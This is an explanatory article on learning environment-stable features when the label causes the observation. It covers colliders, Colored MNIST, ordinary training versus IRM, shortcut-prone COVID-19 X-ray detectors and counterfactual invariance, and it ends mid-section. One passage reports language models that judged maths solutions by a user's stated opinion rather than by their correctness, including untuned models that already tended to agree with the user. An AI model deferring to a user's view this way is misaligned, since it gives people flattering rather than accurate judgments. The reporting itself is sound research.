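# Learning features that stay stable across environments when the label causes the observation

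## What does it mean for a label and an environment both to shape an observation?

Anti-causal prediction is the task of inferring a cause from its effects. Software that diagnoses disease from a chest X-ray does this, because the disease produced the shadows in the image and the software infers the disease from them. The disease is the label Y, and the image is the observation X. The image also depends on the hospital, because hospitals differ in their scanners and protocols. The hospital is an example of an environment, E. Behnam and Wang (2025) use this example in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* and write it as Y → X ← E.

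A model may fail at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, because it may have learned features specific to the training hospitals along with, or instead of, features of the disease. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs that relied on the source of the data rather than on the state of the lungs. A model that used only features with a stable relation to the disease would avoid this problem, but we need some vocabulary from the theory of causation to decide which features those are.

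### Graphs, environments and representations

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain, so the arrow runs from rain to umbrellas. The example comes from Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, who also give the algebra behind the picture. Each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some independent noise. For the X-ray this means X := f(Y, E, U), where U stands for everything else that varies from image to image. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

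P(Y, E, X) = P(Y) · P(E) · P(X | Y, E).

The split matters because we usually assume that each factor can change without changing the others. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature through the same physics, so that relation is about the same in both countries. A model fitted in one country to predict altitude from temperature fits the other poorly.

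An environment is a source of data with its own distribution over X and Y, such as a location, a period or a measuring device. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) made this usage standard, and it points out that common practice discards information about which environment each example came from. The creators of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shuffled images from different writers together so that the training and test data would look alike, and afterwards nobody could check which patterns hold from writer to writer. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well in environments that supplied no training data. The paper formalises this as minimising the model's average error in the worst environment that could arise.

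A neural network first computes features from the raw image X, called the representation φ(X), and a final classifier turns those features into a prediction. The classifier cannot use information that φ discards, so φ is a natural place to remove the hospital's marks.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, drew attention to the fact that prediction can run with the causal arrow or against it. Predicting temperature from altitude is causal prediction. Reading a handwritten digit is anti-causal, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image of a 7. In the causal case the quantity to learn, P(Y | X), is itself the mechanism, and it should survive a change in the inputs. In the anti-causal case the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the model has to learn its inverse through Bayes' rule:

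P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X).

The inverse contains P(Y), the frequency of each label, and so it changes whenever that frequency changes. (The same entanglement is why unlabelled images can help in this direction.)

Label shift is a change in label frequencies between environments. Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of patients with a disease and in 10% of those without it. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has the disease with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), about 89%. In a screening programme where 5% are ill, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%, even though the 80% and 10% rates are the same in both places. Label shift is the mildest of the problems here because anyone who knows the new label frequencies can put them into Bayes' rule and leave those rates unchanged.

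Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal and that this is one reason models generalize poorly to new environments. A well-behaved mechanism can have an ill-behaved inverse, where a small disturbance of the effect leads to a large error about the cause. They concede that inverting the mechanism is often easy when the label is coarse. For example, recovering the label "7" from an image is much easier than recovering the brain state that led someone to write it.

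The causal direction is not always obvious, and the same image can be used for either causal or anti-causal prediction. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would not change, so predicting it from a photograph of a skin lesion is anti-causal. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the lesion, could well change, so predicting that verdict is causal. Labels that researchers extract from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the scan. These differences between labels probably explain why a survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), lists the prediction of labels from medical images as its example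 of *causal* prediction. That is right for labels that people assign by eye. The X-ray case is anti-causal only if Y is the disease itself or a test that does not depend on the image.

### Why "use only the causes" is empty advice here

Much of the early work on stable prediction recommended using only the direct causes of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate why with a chain X₁ → Y → X₂, where X₁ and the noise in Y share a variance σ² that differs between environments. Regressing Y on its cause X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on its effect X₂ gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes from 0.95 when σ² is 10 to 0.67 when σ² is 1.

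Without X₁, the example becomes the X-ray problem, where the disease affects every pixel and the image contains none of the disease's causes. A predictor that uses only causes then has no inputs and can only output the base rate, so it is right half the time when there are two equally common labels. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, call such a predictor "vacuous".

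The advice rests on a very pessimistic assumption about how environments can differ. Arjovsky and colleagues let a new environment replace the equation of any variable except Y. It could, for example, set X₂ to a million regardless of the label. Under changes like that, no effect of Y is a reliable predictor. Real hospitals differ less than this. Pneumonia fills the air spaces of the lung by much the same process in every hospital, whichever scanner records it. Jiang and Veitch therefore hold the causal mechanisms fixed and allow only the distribution of an unobserved common cause to vary between environments. Under this restriction, more predictors remain stable across environments, including some that rely on effects of Y.

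With that restriction, the parts of X that the label affects are either core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, or environment cues, whose distribution given the label varies between environments. The aim is to keep the core features and drop the cues.

### The collider

In Y → X ← E, both arrows point to X, which makes X a *collider*. Two causes that are independent of each other can become dependent once their common effect is known.

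In a small example, half of all patients have a disease, half of all images come from an old scanner, and the two facts are independent. A dark patch appears in the image only if the patient is ill, the scanner is old, or both, and it always appears in those cases. Of the four equally likely combinations, three produce a patch, and the patient is ill in two of those three, so a patch alone puts the probability of disease at 2/3. If the image came from a new scanner, the probability rises to 1, because nothing else could have caused the patch. If it came from an old scanner, the probability falls back to 1/2. The scanner's age therefore gives information about the disease once the patch has been observed, even though the two are independent overall.

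P(Y | X), which a classifier estimates, therefore generally differs between environments even when the disease is equally common in all of them. The exception is an image that identifies its scanner with certainty, because naming the scanner then adds no information. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the outside factor. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, the word "Sandler" in a review makes rating and genre dependent.

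### Three situations behind one graph

Researchers use the graph Y → X ← E to describe at least three different situations, and results that hold in one may not hold in the others.

In the simplest case, the environment adds a disturbance to X that has nothing to do with Y. For example, one hospital's scanner might make every image a little brighter, whether the patient is ill or healthy. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift, and their example is a model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. They separate the patient's true anatomy from the image of it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* makes the same distinction, with the measuring function changing while the thing measured stays the same. The extra brightness by itself is not evidence about the disease, but it can hide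 or imitate a core feature. Standard pipelines try to remove it by normalising intensities.

It is more dangerous when the environment changes how strongly a feature follows the label. The feature is still evidence about Y in each environment, but the strength of that evidence varies, and its sign may even change. Castro and colleagues describe a medical version called manifestation shift, in which the same disease affects anatomy differently in different populations. They judge that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about the form of the change, which is a good reason to look for features that do not shift. Y and E may still be independent, so the graph does not need to change, but E now affects the link between Y and part of X.

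Finally, Y and E may be associated, as when a specialist hospital receives sicker patients. The graph as drawn rules this out, because its only path between Y and E runs through the collider X and is closed unless we condition on X. An association therefore needs an extra link. This can be a common cause, such as local air pollution that affects both who falls ill and which hospital they attend. It can also be selection, when inclusion in the dataset depends on both variables, so that restricting the data to included cases conditions on a collider. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films reach that number while most romantic comedies do, genre predicts rating within the dataset even if it does not in general.

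Label shift belongs to this last situation, and it can make a previously uninformative mark predictive of the label. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of lung images, and 80% of the images from one show disease, compared with 20% from the other. A model that detects only which hospital's scanner took the image can be right 80% of the time by predicting the more common label at that hospital.

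Which situation applies often depends on how one explains the data. In a well-known thought experiment, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed it, attribute this to selection bias. One could equally say that being a cow causes an animal to be on grass, more reliably in some countries than in others.

### The running example

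A standard toy example illustrates the second situation. The two labels, + and −, are equally common. Each observation has two features, a shape and a colour, and each feature either matches the label or does not. Shape matches 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches 90% of the time in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Given the label, shape and colour are independent. Shape is therefore a core feature, and colour is an environment cue.

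| Environment | Colour matches label | P(label is +) if shape is + | ... and colour is also + | ... but colour is − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | 75% | 96% | 25% |
| Training 2 | 80% | 75% | 92% | 43% |
| Test | 10% | 75% | 25% | 96% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. In the first training environment, for example, a + shape with a − colour has probability 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 under label + and 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 under label −, so the probability of label + is 0.075 / 0.300, or 25%. Shape alone supports the same conclusion in every environment, but when colour is also used, the right conclusion depends on the environment and reverses in the test environment. Ordinary training favours colour because it is the stronger signal in both training environments.

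These figures reproduce the structure of Colored MNIST, the benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits coloured red or green. In *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the benchmark, the target is 75% test accuracy, the most that shape alone allows. The two-feature version comes from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, and differs from the original in the causal direction between shape and label. Arjovsky and colleagues start with the digit, assign a preliminary label (0–4 or 5–9), flip that label a quarter of the time, and then choose the colour from the flipped label. Shape is therefore a cause of the final label, and the advice to use only the causes is sound. Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and generate both features from it, so neither feature is a cause and the same advice would select neither.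 When the labels are equally common, the two procedures produce identical data, so one cannot tell from the data which was used, and shape is the feature worth keeping in both.

The example is simpler than most real problems. Its equal label frequencies rule out label shift. If 90% of cases were +, a + shape would imply label + with probability 96% instead of 75%, even though the distribution of shape given the label had not changed. The example also has only one kind of link between colour and label. Ahuja and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST with other links. In one, they chose colours at random and then kept or discarded each image according to whether its colour agreed with its label. The colour frequencies given the label were the same as in the original, 90%, 80% and 10%. With 60,000 images, ordinary training had a test error of 72% on the original version and 8% on the selected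 one. This does not show that selection is harmless, because the two versions also differ in label noise. In the selected version the digit determines the label without error, so colour adds nothing for a model that reads shapes well. In the original, a quarter of the labels disagree with the shape, and colour helps to predict which ones. With the same label noise, P(Y | X) would have varied between environments in the selected version too.

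## Why does ordinary training pick up environment cues?

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and fits a model to minimise the average error. In the running example, with two training environments of equal size, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled examples and shape matches it in 75%. Pooling hides that colour's match rate is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, while shape's is 75% in both.

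The best pooled predictor weighs the two features by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero for an even chance and grow as p approaches 1. Shape contributes ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 and colour contributes ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73. Because the features are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the contributions add:

log-odds that the label is + = ±1.10 (shape) ± 1.73 (colour).

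If both features are +, the total is 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. If they disagree, the number for colour is larger, and the predictor assigns a probability of 65% to the label indicated by colour. The predictor therefore always chooses that label, and shape affects only its confidence. It is right 85% of the time on the training data but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where shape alone would be right 75% of the time. Its confidence does not reveal this failure, because in the 30% of test cases where the features agree, it is 94% confident but right only a quarter of the time.

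No rule based on shape and colour has a lower error on the pooled training data than this predictor. More examples from the same environments would only make the estimates of 85% and 75% more precise. Changing the proportions of the two environments would not help either, because colour's pooled rate would stay between 80% and 90%, above shape's 75%. One might instead minimise the error in the worst training environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. A different kind of environment would help. If a third of the data came from an environment where colour matched the label 10% of the time, colour's pooled rate would fall to 60% and its log-odds to 0.41, and the best predictor would follow shape.

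When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network with ERM on Colored MNIST, it reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment. The first network's training accuracy is higher than any rule based on shape and colour should achieve, so it had probably memorised some individual images as well.

### Three ways for a cue to become useful

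Colour is useful because it follows the label, with a strength that depends on the environment. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, prove a general version of the sum above for anti-causal data in which the core content and the cue are independent given the label. The log-odds of an ideally trained classifier equal the log-odds that the core content alone supports, plus a constant that depends only on the cue's value s:

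λ(s) = ln [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

Both probabilities describe the training data. The constant is zero only if s is equally common under the two labels, so such a classifier uses even a weakly associated cue. The cue reverses the predicted label whenever it opposes the core evidence and that evidence is weaker than λ, so difficult cases are misclassified first.

A cue can also predict a label because it identifies an environment in which that label is common. In the earlier example of two hospitals, where 80% and 20% of the images show disease, the scanner's mark carries no information about who is ill within either hospital. In the pooled data, the mark has log-odds of ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39, which is more than shape has in the running example. Such a cue is harder to notice than one like colour, because anyone who studied one hospital at a time would find no association. If a third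 hospital buys the first one's scanner but finds disease in only 20% of its images, a model that relies on the mark alone will be right 20% of the time there. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example with film reviews. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, any word that reveals the genre helps to predict the rating.

Finally, a cue can help a model to subtract a disturbance. Suppose that an image provides two measurements,

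X₁ = Y + E and X₂ = E,

where Y is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and E is the brightness that the hospital's scanner adds, independently of Y. X₁ could be the brightness of the lungs and X₂ the brightness of an empty corner of the image. X₂ alone is useless for diagnosis, but X₁ − X₂ equals Y exactly. If there are three equally common scanners, with E equal to −2, 0 and 2, the best classifier is right 50% of the time from X₂, 67% of the time from X₁, and always from both. (With X₁ alone, a value of 1 is ambiguous, because it comes equally often from an ill patient with E = 0 and a healthy one with E = 2.) This is the collider effect again: X₂ becomes informative about Y once X₁ is known.

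X₂ is an environment cue because its distribution given the label differs between hospitals, but using it does no harm here. Subtracting it from X₁ still works at a new hospital where E is 10. The subtraction fails only if the two measurements no longer share the same disturbance, for example because the new hospital blacks out the corners of its images. A model that puts a large weight on a cue can therefore still work elsewhere. Some independence conditions permit X₁ − X₂, and others rule it out.

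### The COVID-19 detectors

The best-known medical case is an extreme version of the hospital example. In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, and the positive images from a collection of 408 that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites.

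The detector did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones. They had expected fewer shortcuts, since the Spanish positives and negatives came from one region, but performance dropped again. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same drop, so excess capacity did not explain it. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differing definitions of "positive" did not explain it either.

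The most direct evidence comes from editing the images. X-rays carry a small marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers in one pair of images. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase in the odds of about a millionfold. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their p-values, none of these had a larger effect than the marker on the positive image, and about four did on the negative one. The marker can therefore outweigh the appearance of the lungs, though a single pair can't show how often it decides a diagnosis.

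Testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that uses it will pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their detector's performance came from signs of disease.

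How the data were assembled seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each look for one suspicious image property, and found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other cues, such as differences in markers or posture. More recent work replaces hand-made edits with generated ones. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built a generator that changes one attribute of an X-ray, such as the view or the patient's sex, and report that its images reveal shortcuts in a medical classifier.

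### Whether longer training removes a shortcut

In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek calls the COVID-19 arrangement "worst-case confounding" and says that techniques that work on weaker associations fail when the association is perfect. A simulation by Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, shows how large the difference can be. A network had to predict a sound from a video. One of eight events determined the sound, apart from its loudness and some noise. The video also had one of eight appearances, which did not affect the sound. In training, the appearance matched the event with a set probability and was otherwise random, while in the test it was always random. Xu and colleagues made the event harder to read from the video than the appearance was. The table gives the squared error in the test after different amounts of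 training.

| Share of training examples with matched appearance | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| 95% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

At 99%, the network relies on appearance early in training, but the few mismatched examples cause errors, and further training corrects these by making the network use the event. At 100%, there are no mismatched examples. Xu and colleagues prove that a predictor using only the appearance then has the same training error as one using the event, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. Longer training increased the reliance on appearance, and a network with 400 times as many parameters did no better.

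The rows below 100% are consistent with the ERM calculation. In the simulation, the event almost completely determines the sound, so appearance adds nothing once a network has learned to recognise the event, just as colour added nothing in the version of Colored MNIST without label noise. With the noisy labels of the running example, the best pooled predictor uses colour no matter how long training lasts. Longer training helps only when the core features are sufficient by themselves and the training data contain some exceptions to the shortcut.

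When an environment cue is perfectly confounded with the real feature, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Xu and colleagues also used moving handwritten digits, where the direction of motion determined the sound and colour matched direction in every training example. When the digits moved far across a clean image, the network got every test case right. When they moved a short way through visual noise, accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. As a general explanation, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that common training procedures favour the simplest solution that fits the data, and that a spurious pattern is often simpler than the real one.

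### Evidence from current models

It is harder to demonstrate a shortcut in a model whose training data nobody controlled. Xu and colleagues edited 24 real videos and gave them to MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for silent video. Turning a video grey changed the main category of the generated sound in 62% of runs, compared with 22% for a barely visible change in brightness. That looks like reliance on colour, but random noise of the same overall magnitude changed the category in 60% of runs. MMAudio is sensitive to disturbances in general, and the experiment does not show a colour shortcut. (In the X-ray study, by contrast, the random patches had much less effect than the markers.)

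The evidence is stronger for language models. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They ended each input with a user's opinion. In training, "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, averaged 0.961 when the opinions followed the training pattern and 0.062 when they followed the reverse pattern, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy in the reversed test was 5.9%, close to the 5% that a model would get by using only the opinion.

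A second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. This task is much easier for the models. After training on data in which the cue was uninformative, they reached an AUROC of 0.95 on biographies and about 0.71 on mathematics. After training at a cue strength of 75%, where λ is about 1.10 in both tasks, AUROC with the cue reversed fell to 0.88 on biographies and 0.38 on mathematics. It fell much further on mathematics because the core evidence was weaker there, as the sum of log-odds implies. At 95% strength, AUROC fell to 0.27 even on biographies.

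This can happen without fine-tuning on skewed data. The same six models, before any fine-tuning, scored 0.948 on mathematics when the user's opinions were mostly right and 0.113 when they were mostly wrong. Gender had a much smaller effect on the untuned models, with scores of 0.81 and 0.76. The models evidently already tended to agree with the user, though the experiment does not show which part of their earlier training caused this. Much larger models may judge the mathematics better, which would make their answers depend less on the user's opinion.

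## Which independence condition fits this causal structure?

Ordinary training uses environment cues because they lower the average error, so avoiding them takes an extra requirement on the representation φ(X). It has to be a requirement that one can check in the data, since nobody has a list of which features are cues. Researchers mostly use three, each of which makes some quantity independent of the environment E (the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given"):

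Conditional invariance: φ(X) ⊥ E | Y

Marginal invariance: φ(X) ⊥ E

Predictive invariance: Y ⊥ E | φ(X)

For X-rays, conditional invariance means that the features of ill patients have the same distribution at every hospital, and so do the features of healthy patients. Marginal invariance means that the features of all patients taken together have the same distribution at every hospital. Predictive invariance means that a patient with given features is equally likely to be ill at every hospital.

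Research on fairness uses the same three conditions, with a protected group such as race or sex in place of the environment and a prediction in place of the representation. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) match equalised odds to conditional invariance, demographic parity to marginal invariance, and calibration (also known as sufficiency) to predictive invariance. A bank that satisfies demographic parity approves the same share of men as of women. Under equalised odds, it approves the same share of men as of women among those who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. Under calibration, approved men and approved women repay at the same rate.

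### What the graph implies

Suppose that C is a part of the image that the environment does not touch. Then C := g(Y, U), where U is noise that is independent of both Y and E. Among patients with the label y, C equals g(y, U), which does not involve E, so

P(C | Y = y, E = e) = P(g(y, U)) for every environment e.

This is conditional invariance. It holds even if the label and the environment are associated, because the environment gives information about C only through the label, which is already known.

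The derivation holds only if the noise is independent of the environment. If one hospital has older patients than another, and pneumonia looks different in older lungs, then C differs between the hospitals among ill patients even though the scanners don't affect it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their version of the argument and note that enforcing the condition then discards more information than necessary.

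The other two conditions do not follow from the graph alone. For the same feature C,

P(C | e) = Σ_y P(C | y) · P(y | e) and P(y | C, e) = P(C | y) · P(y | e) / P(C | e).

Both expressions contain P(y | e), the label frequency in the environment. If label frequencies are the same in every environment, C satisfies all three conditions, but under label shift it generally satisfies only the first.

### The three conditions in the running example

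The table applies the conditions to shape and colour in the two training environments. "Equal labels" means that half the cases are + in both environments. "Label shift" means that the share falls to 20% in the second. Each cell gives the figure for the first environment and then the second, and a feature passes if they agree. (The corresponding figures for − lead to the same verdicts.)

| Condition and quantity | Shape, equal labels | Colour, equal labels | Shape, label shift | Colour, label shift |
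|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(feature + given label +) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Marginal: P(feature +) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.32 |
| Predictive: P(label + given feature +) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.50 |

With equal labels, shape satisfies both conditional and predictive invariance, and colour satisfies neither. Each feature satisfies marginal invariance on its own, but the pair does not, because both are + in 35% of cases in the first environment and 32.5% in the second. A model trained under marginal invariance would therefore keep colour, which is more accurate in training, and drop shape.

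Unlabelled images from the test environment would not reveal the mistake, because colour is + half the time there too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call this kind of feature label-flipping, meaning that its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the training and target data. They identify such features as a danger for methods that match the overall feature distribution between labelled training data and unlabelled target data.

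Under label shift, shape satisfies conditional invariance but not marginal or predictive invariance. Checking every function of shape and colour shows that only a constant satisfies marginal invariance, and a constant cannot predict anything. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about recognising cows, noting that if the share of pictures with cows varies between environments, matching the overall distribution forces the model to discard the information about cows. No function satisfies predictive invariance. Even a constant fails, because without any features the probability of + is 50% in one environment and 20% in the other.

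Under label shift, marginal and predictive invariance are also incompatible in general. If both held, P(y | e) would equal Σ_φ P(y | φ) · P(φ), which does not depend on e, so there could be no label shift. This is a simple case of the impossibility theorems that Anthis and Veitch cite, under which no predictor can satisfy all three fairness criteria except in special cases, such as when label rates are equal across groups.

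### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is the best-known method based on predictive invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation φ for which a single classifier w is optimal in all training environments at once. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w ∘ φ) in every training environment e.

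With squared error or cross-entropy, the optimal classifier outputs the average label among cases with the same features. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment, for all feature values the environments share. With two labels, the average is the probability of +, so on those shared values the constraint is the same as predictive invariance. With a continuous label, the constraint is weaker than predictive invariance, because the averages must agree but the spread around them may differ.

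It is hard to check that a classifier is optimal among all possible classifiers, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It asks only whether multiplying the model's output by a constant w would reduce the error in any environment. The penalty for each environment is

λ · (dR_e(w · φ) / dw at w = 1)²,

where λ sets its strength. The best pooled predictor in the running example, with log-odds of ±1.10 for shape and ±1.73 for colour, has a derivative of −0.058 in the first training environment and +0.058 in the second. It is slightly underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does nothing about them, but their squares do not cancel. A predictor that uses only shape, with log-odds of ±1.10, has a derivative of zero in both environments. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test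 environment, far above ordinary training and a few points below the network that saw only grey images.

Label shift is a problem for IRM when the label causes the features. By Bayes' rule, the optimal prediction depends on how common each label is, so in general no single classifier is optimal in environments with different label frequencies. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, demonstrate this with the running example. They used four training environments in which colour matched the label 80% to 95% of the time and the share of + labels ranged from 10% to 90%. In the test environment, the two labels were equally common and colour matched the label 10% of the time. The table gives the log-odds of + from the trained models.

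| Shape and colour | IRM | IRM after equalising label frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| + and − | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| − and + | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| − and − | −3.19 | −1.03 |

The IRM model still used colour. It predicted + only when both features were +, and would be right in 42.5% of test cases. The second model differed only in weighting each example by P₀(Y) / P_e(Y), where P₀ is a fixed set of label frequencies. This gives every environment the same label frequencies. The second model almost ignored colour, and its log-odds were close to the ±1.10 that shape alone supports, which gives 75% accuracy. Wang and Veitch observe that people who use IRM often apply this weighting without reporting it.

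The unweighted model fails partly because of how training balanced the penalty against the error. A shape-only predictor with log-odds of ±1.10 has 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time whatever the label frequencies, so IRMv1 would not penalise it in any of the four environments. But models that use colour and exploit the label frequencies have a lower training error, and the penalty was evidently too weak to offset this.

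IRM can work well on anti-causal data when label frequencies are stable. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, treating the genre as a cause of the text. They inserted a neutral word such as "pine" or "ash" throughout each description. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Both genres were equally common in every environment. Test accuracy was 14.7% with ordinary training and 72.8% with IRM. They did not run the experiment with label shift, but their derivation from Bayes' rule predicts the difficulty that Wang and Veitch found.

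However, equalising label frequencies can disrupt a stable relation. Wang and Veitch repeated their experiment with the causal direction between shape and label reversed. They drew the shape first, with frequencies that varied between environments, and then generated a label that matched it 75% of the time. Plain IRM now recovered the shape-only predictor, while the weighted version gave log-odds of 0 for every input. After weighting, shape matched the label about 61% of the time in two of the environments and 72% in the other two, so shape no longer looked invariant.

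The same reversal affects conditional invariance, so the right feature can satisfy a condition in one causal structure and violate it in another. If shape causes the label and the share of + shapes falls from 50% to 20%, P(label + | shape +) stays at 0.75, but P(shape + | label +) drops from 0.75 to 0.43. These are the figures from the label-shift table with shape and label exchanged.

### Counterfactual invariance

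To say which condition is right for which structure, one needs a definition of the goal that does not depend on any of the three. Veitch and colleagues propose counterfactual invariance. Let Z be a factor that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the observation that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance requires that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

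f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is the scanner, this means that every patient would receive the same prediction from any scanner. Nobody can test this directly in ordinary data, because each patient usually has only one image. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that any counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in the observed data. Their Theorem 3.2 has three parts:

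- If the label causes the observation, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- If the observation causes the label, and Y and Z may share a common cause but are not subject to selection, then f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the observation causes the label, and Y and Z may be subject to selection but have no common cause, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This part also assumes that the association is "purely spurious": once Z and the part of X that Z does not affect are known, the rest of X gives no further information about Y.

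The reasoning is the same as for feature C above. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of X that Z does not affect, and the causal graph determines how that part relates to Z and Y.

The theorem concerns a recorded factor Z, which can vary within a single dataset, whereas E labels whole datasets. In some problems Z and E are the same, such as when each hospital has one scanner and the hospitals differ in nothing else. Veitch and colleagues give an example where they differ, with product reviews in which Z is the score and E is the website that published the review. One might want predictions that do not respond to the score without requiring them to be the same had the review appeared on another website. Veitch and colleagues call it "essentially a coincidence" that the anti-causal condition has the same form for Z and for E.

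They also tested whether the choice of condition matters in practice. They added an artificial mark to common words in clothing reviews, for instance replacing "the" with "thexxxxx", and trained a language model to predict each review's score. They then switched the mark in each test review and counted how often the prediction changed. By their theorem, the conditional penalty fits this task because the score causes the text. The lowest rate of changed predictions was 1.4% with that penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. In a second anti-causal task, with natural reviews, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in the irrelevant factor than it was without any penalty.

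### Matching conditions to structures

Wang and Veitch extend this to the case where only the environment is recorded. Their example is a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The clinics differed in lighting, camera condition and use of eye drops to widen the pupil. The program should ignore such factors, but nobody has listed or measured them all. Wang and Veitch represent them as an unobserved variable Z, which affects the image but not the disease. An unobserved common cause U links Z to the disease, for example when staff leave the light on for patients who see poorly. Environments differ only in the distribution of U, and all causal relations stay the same.

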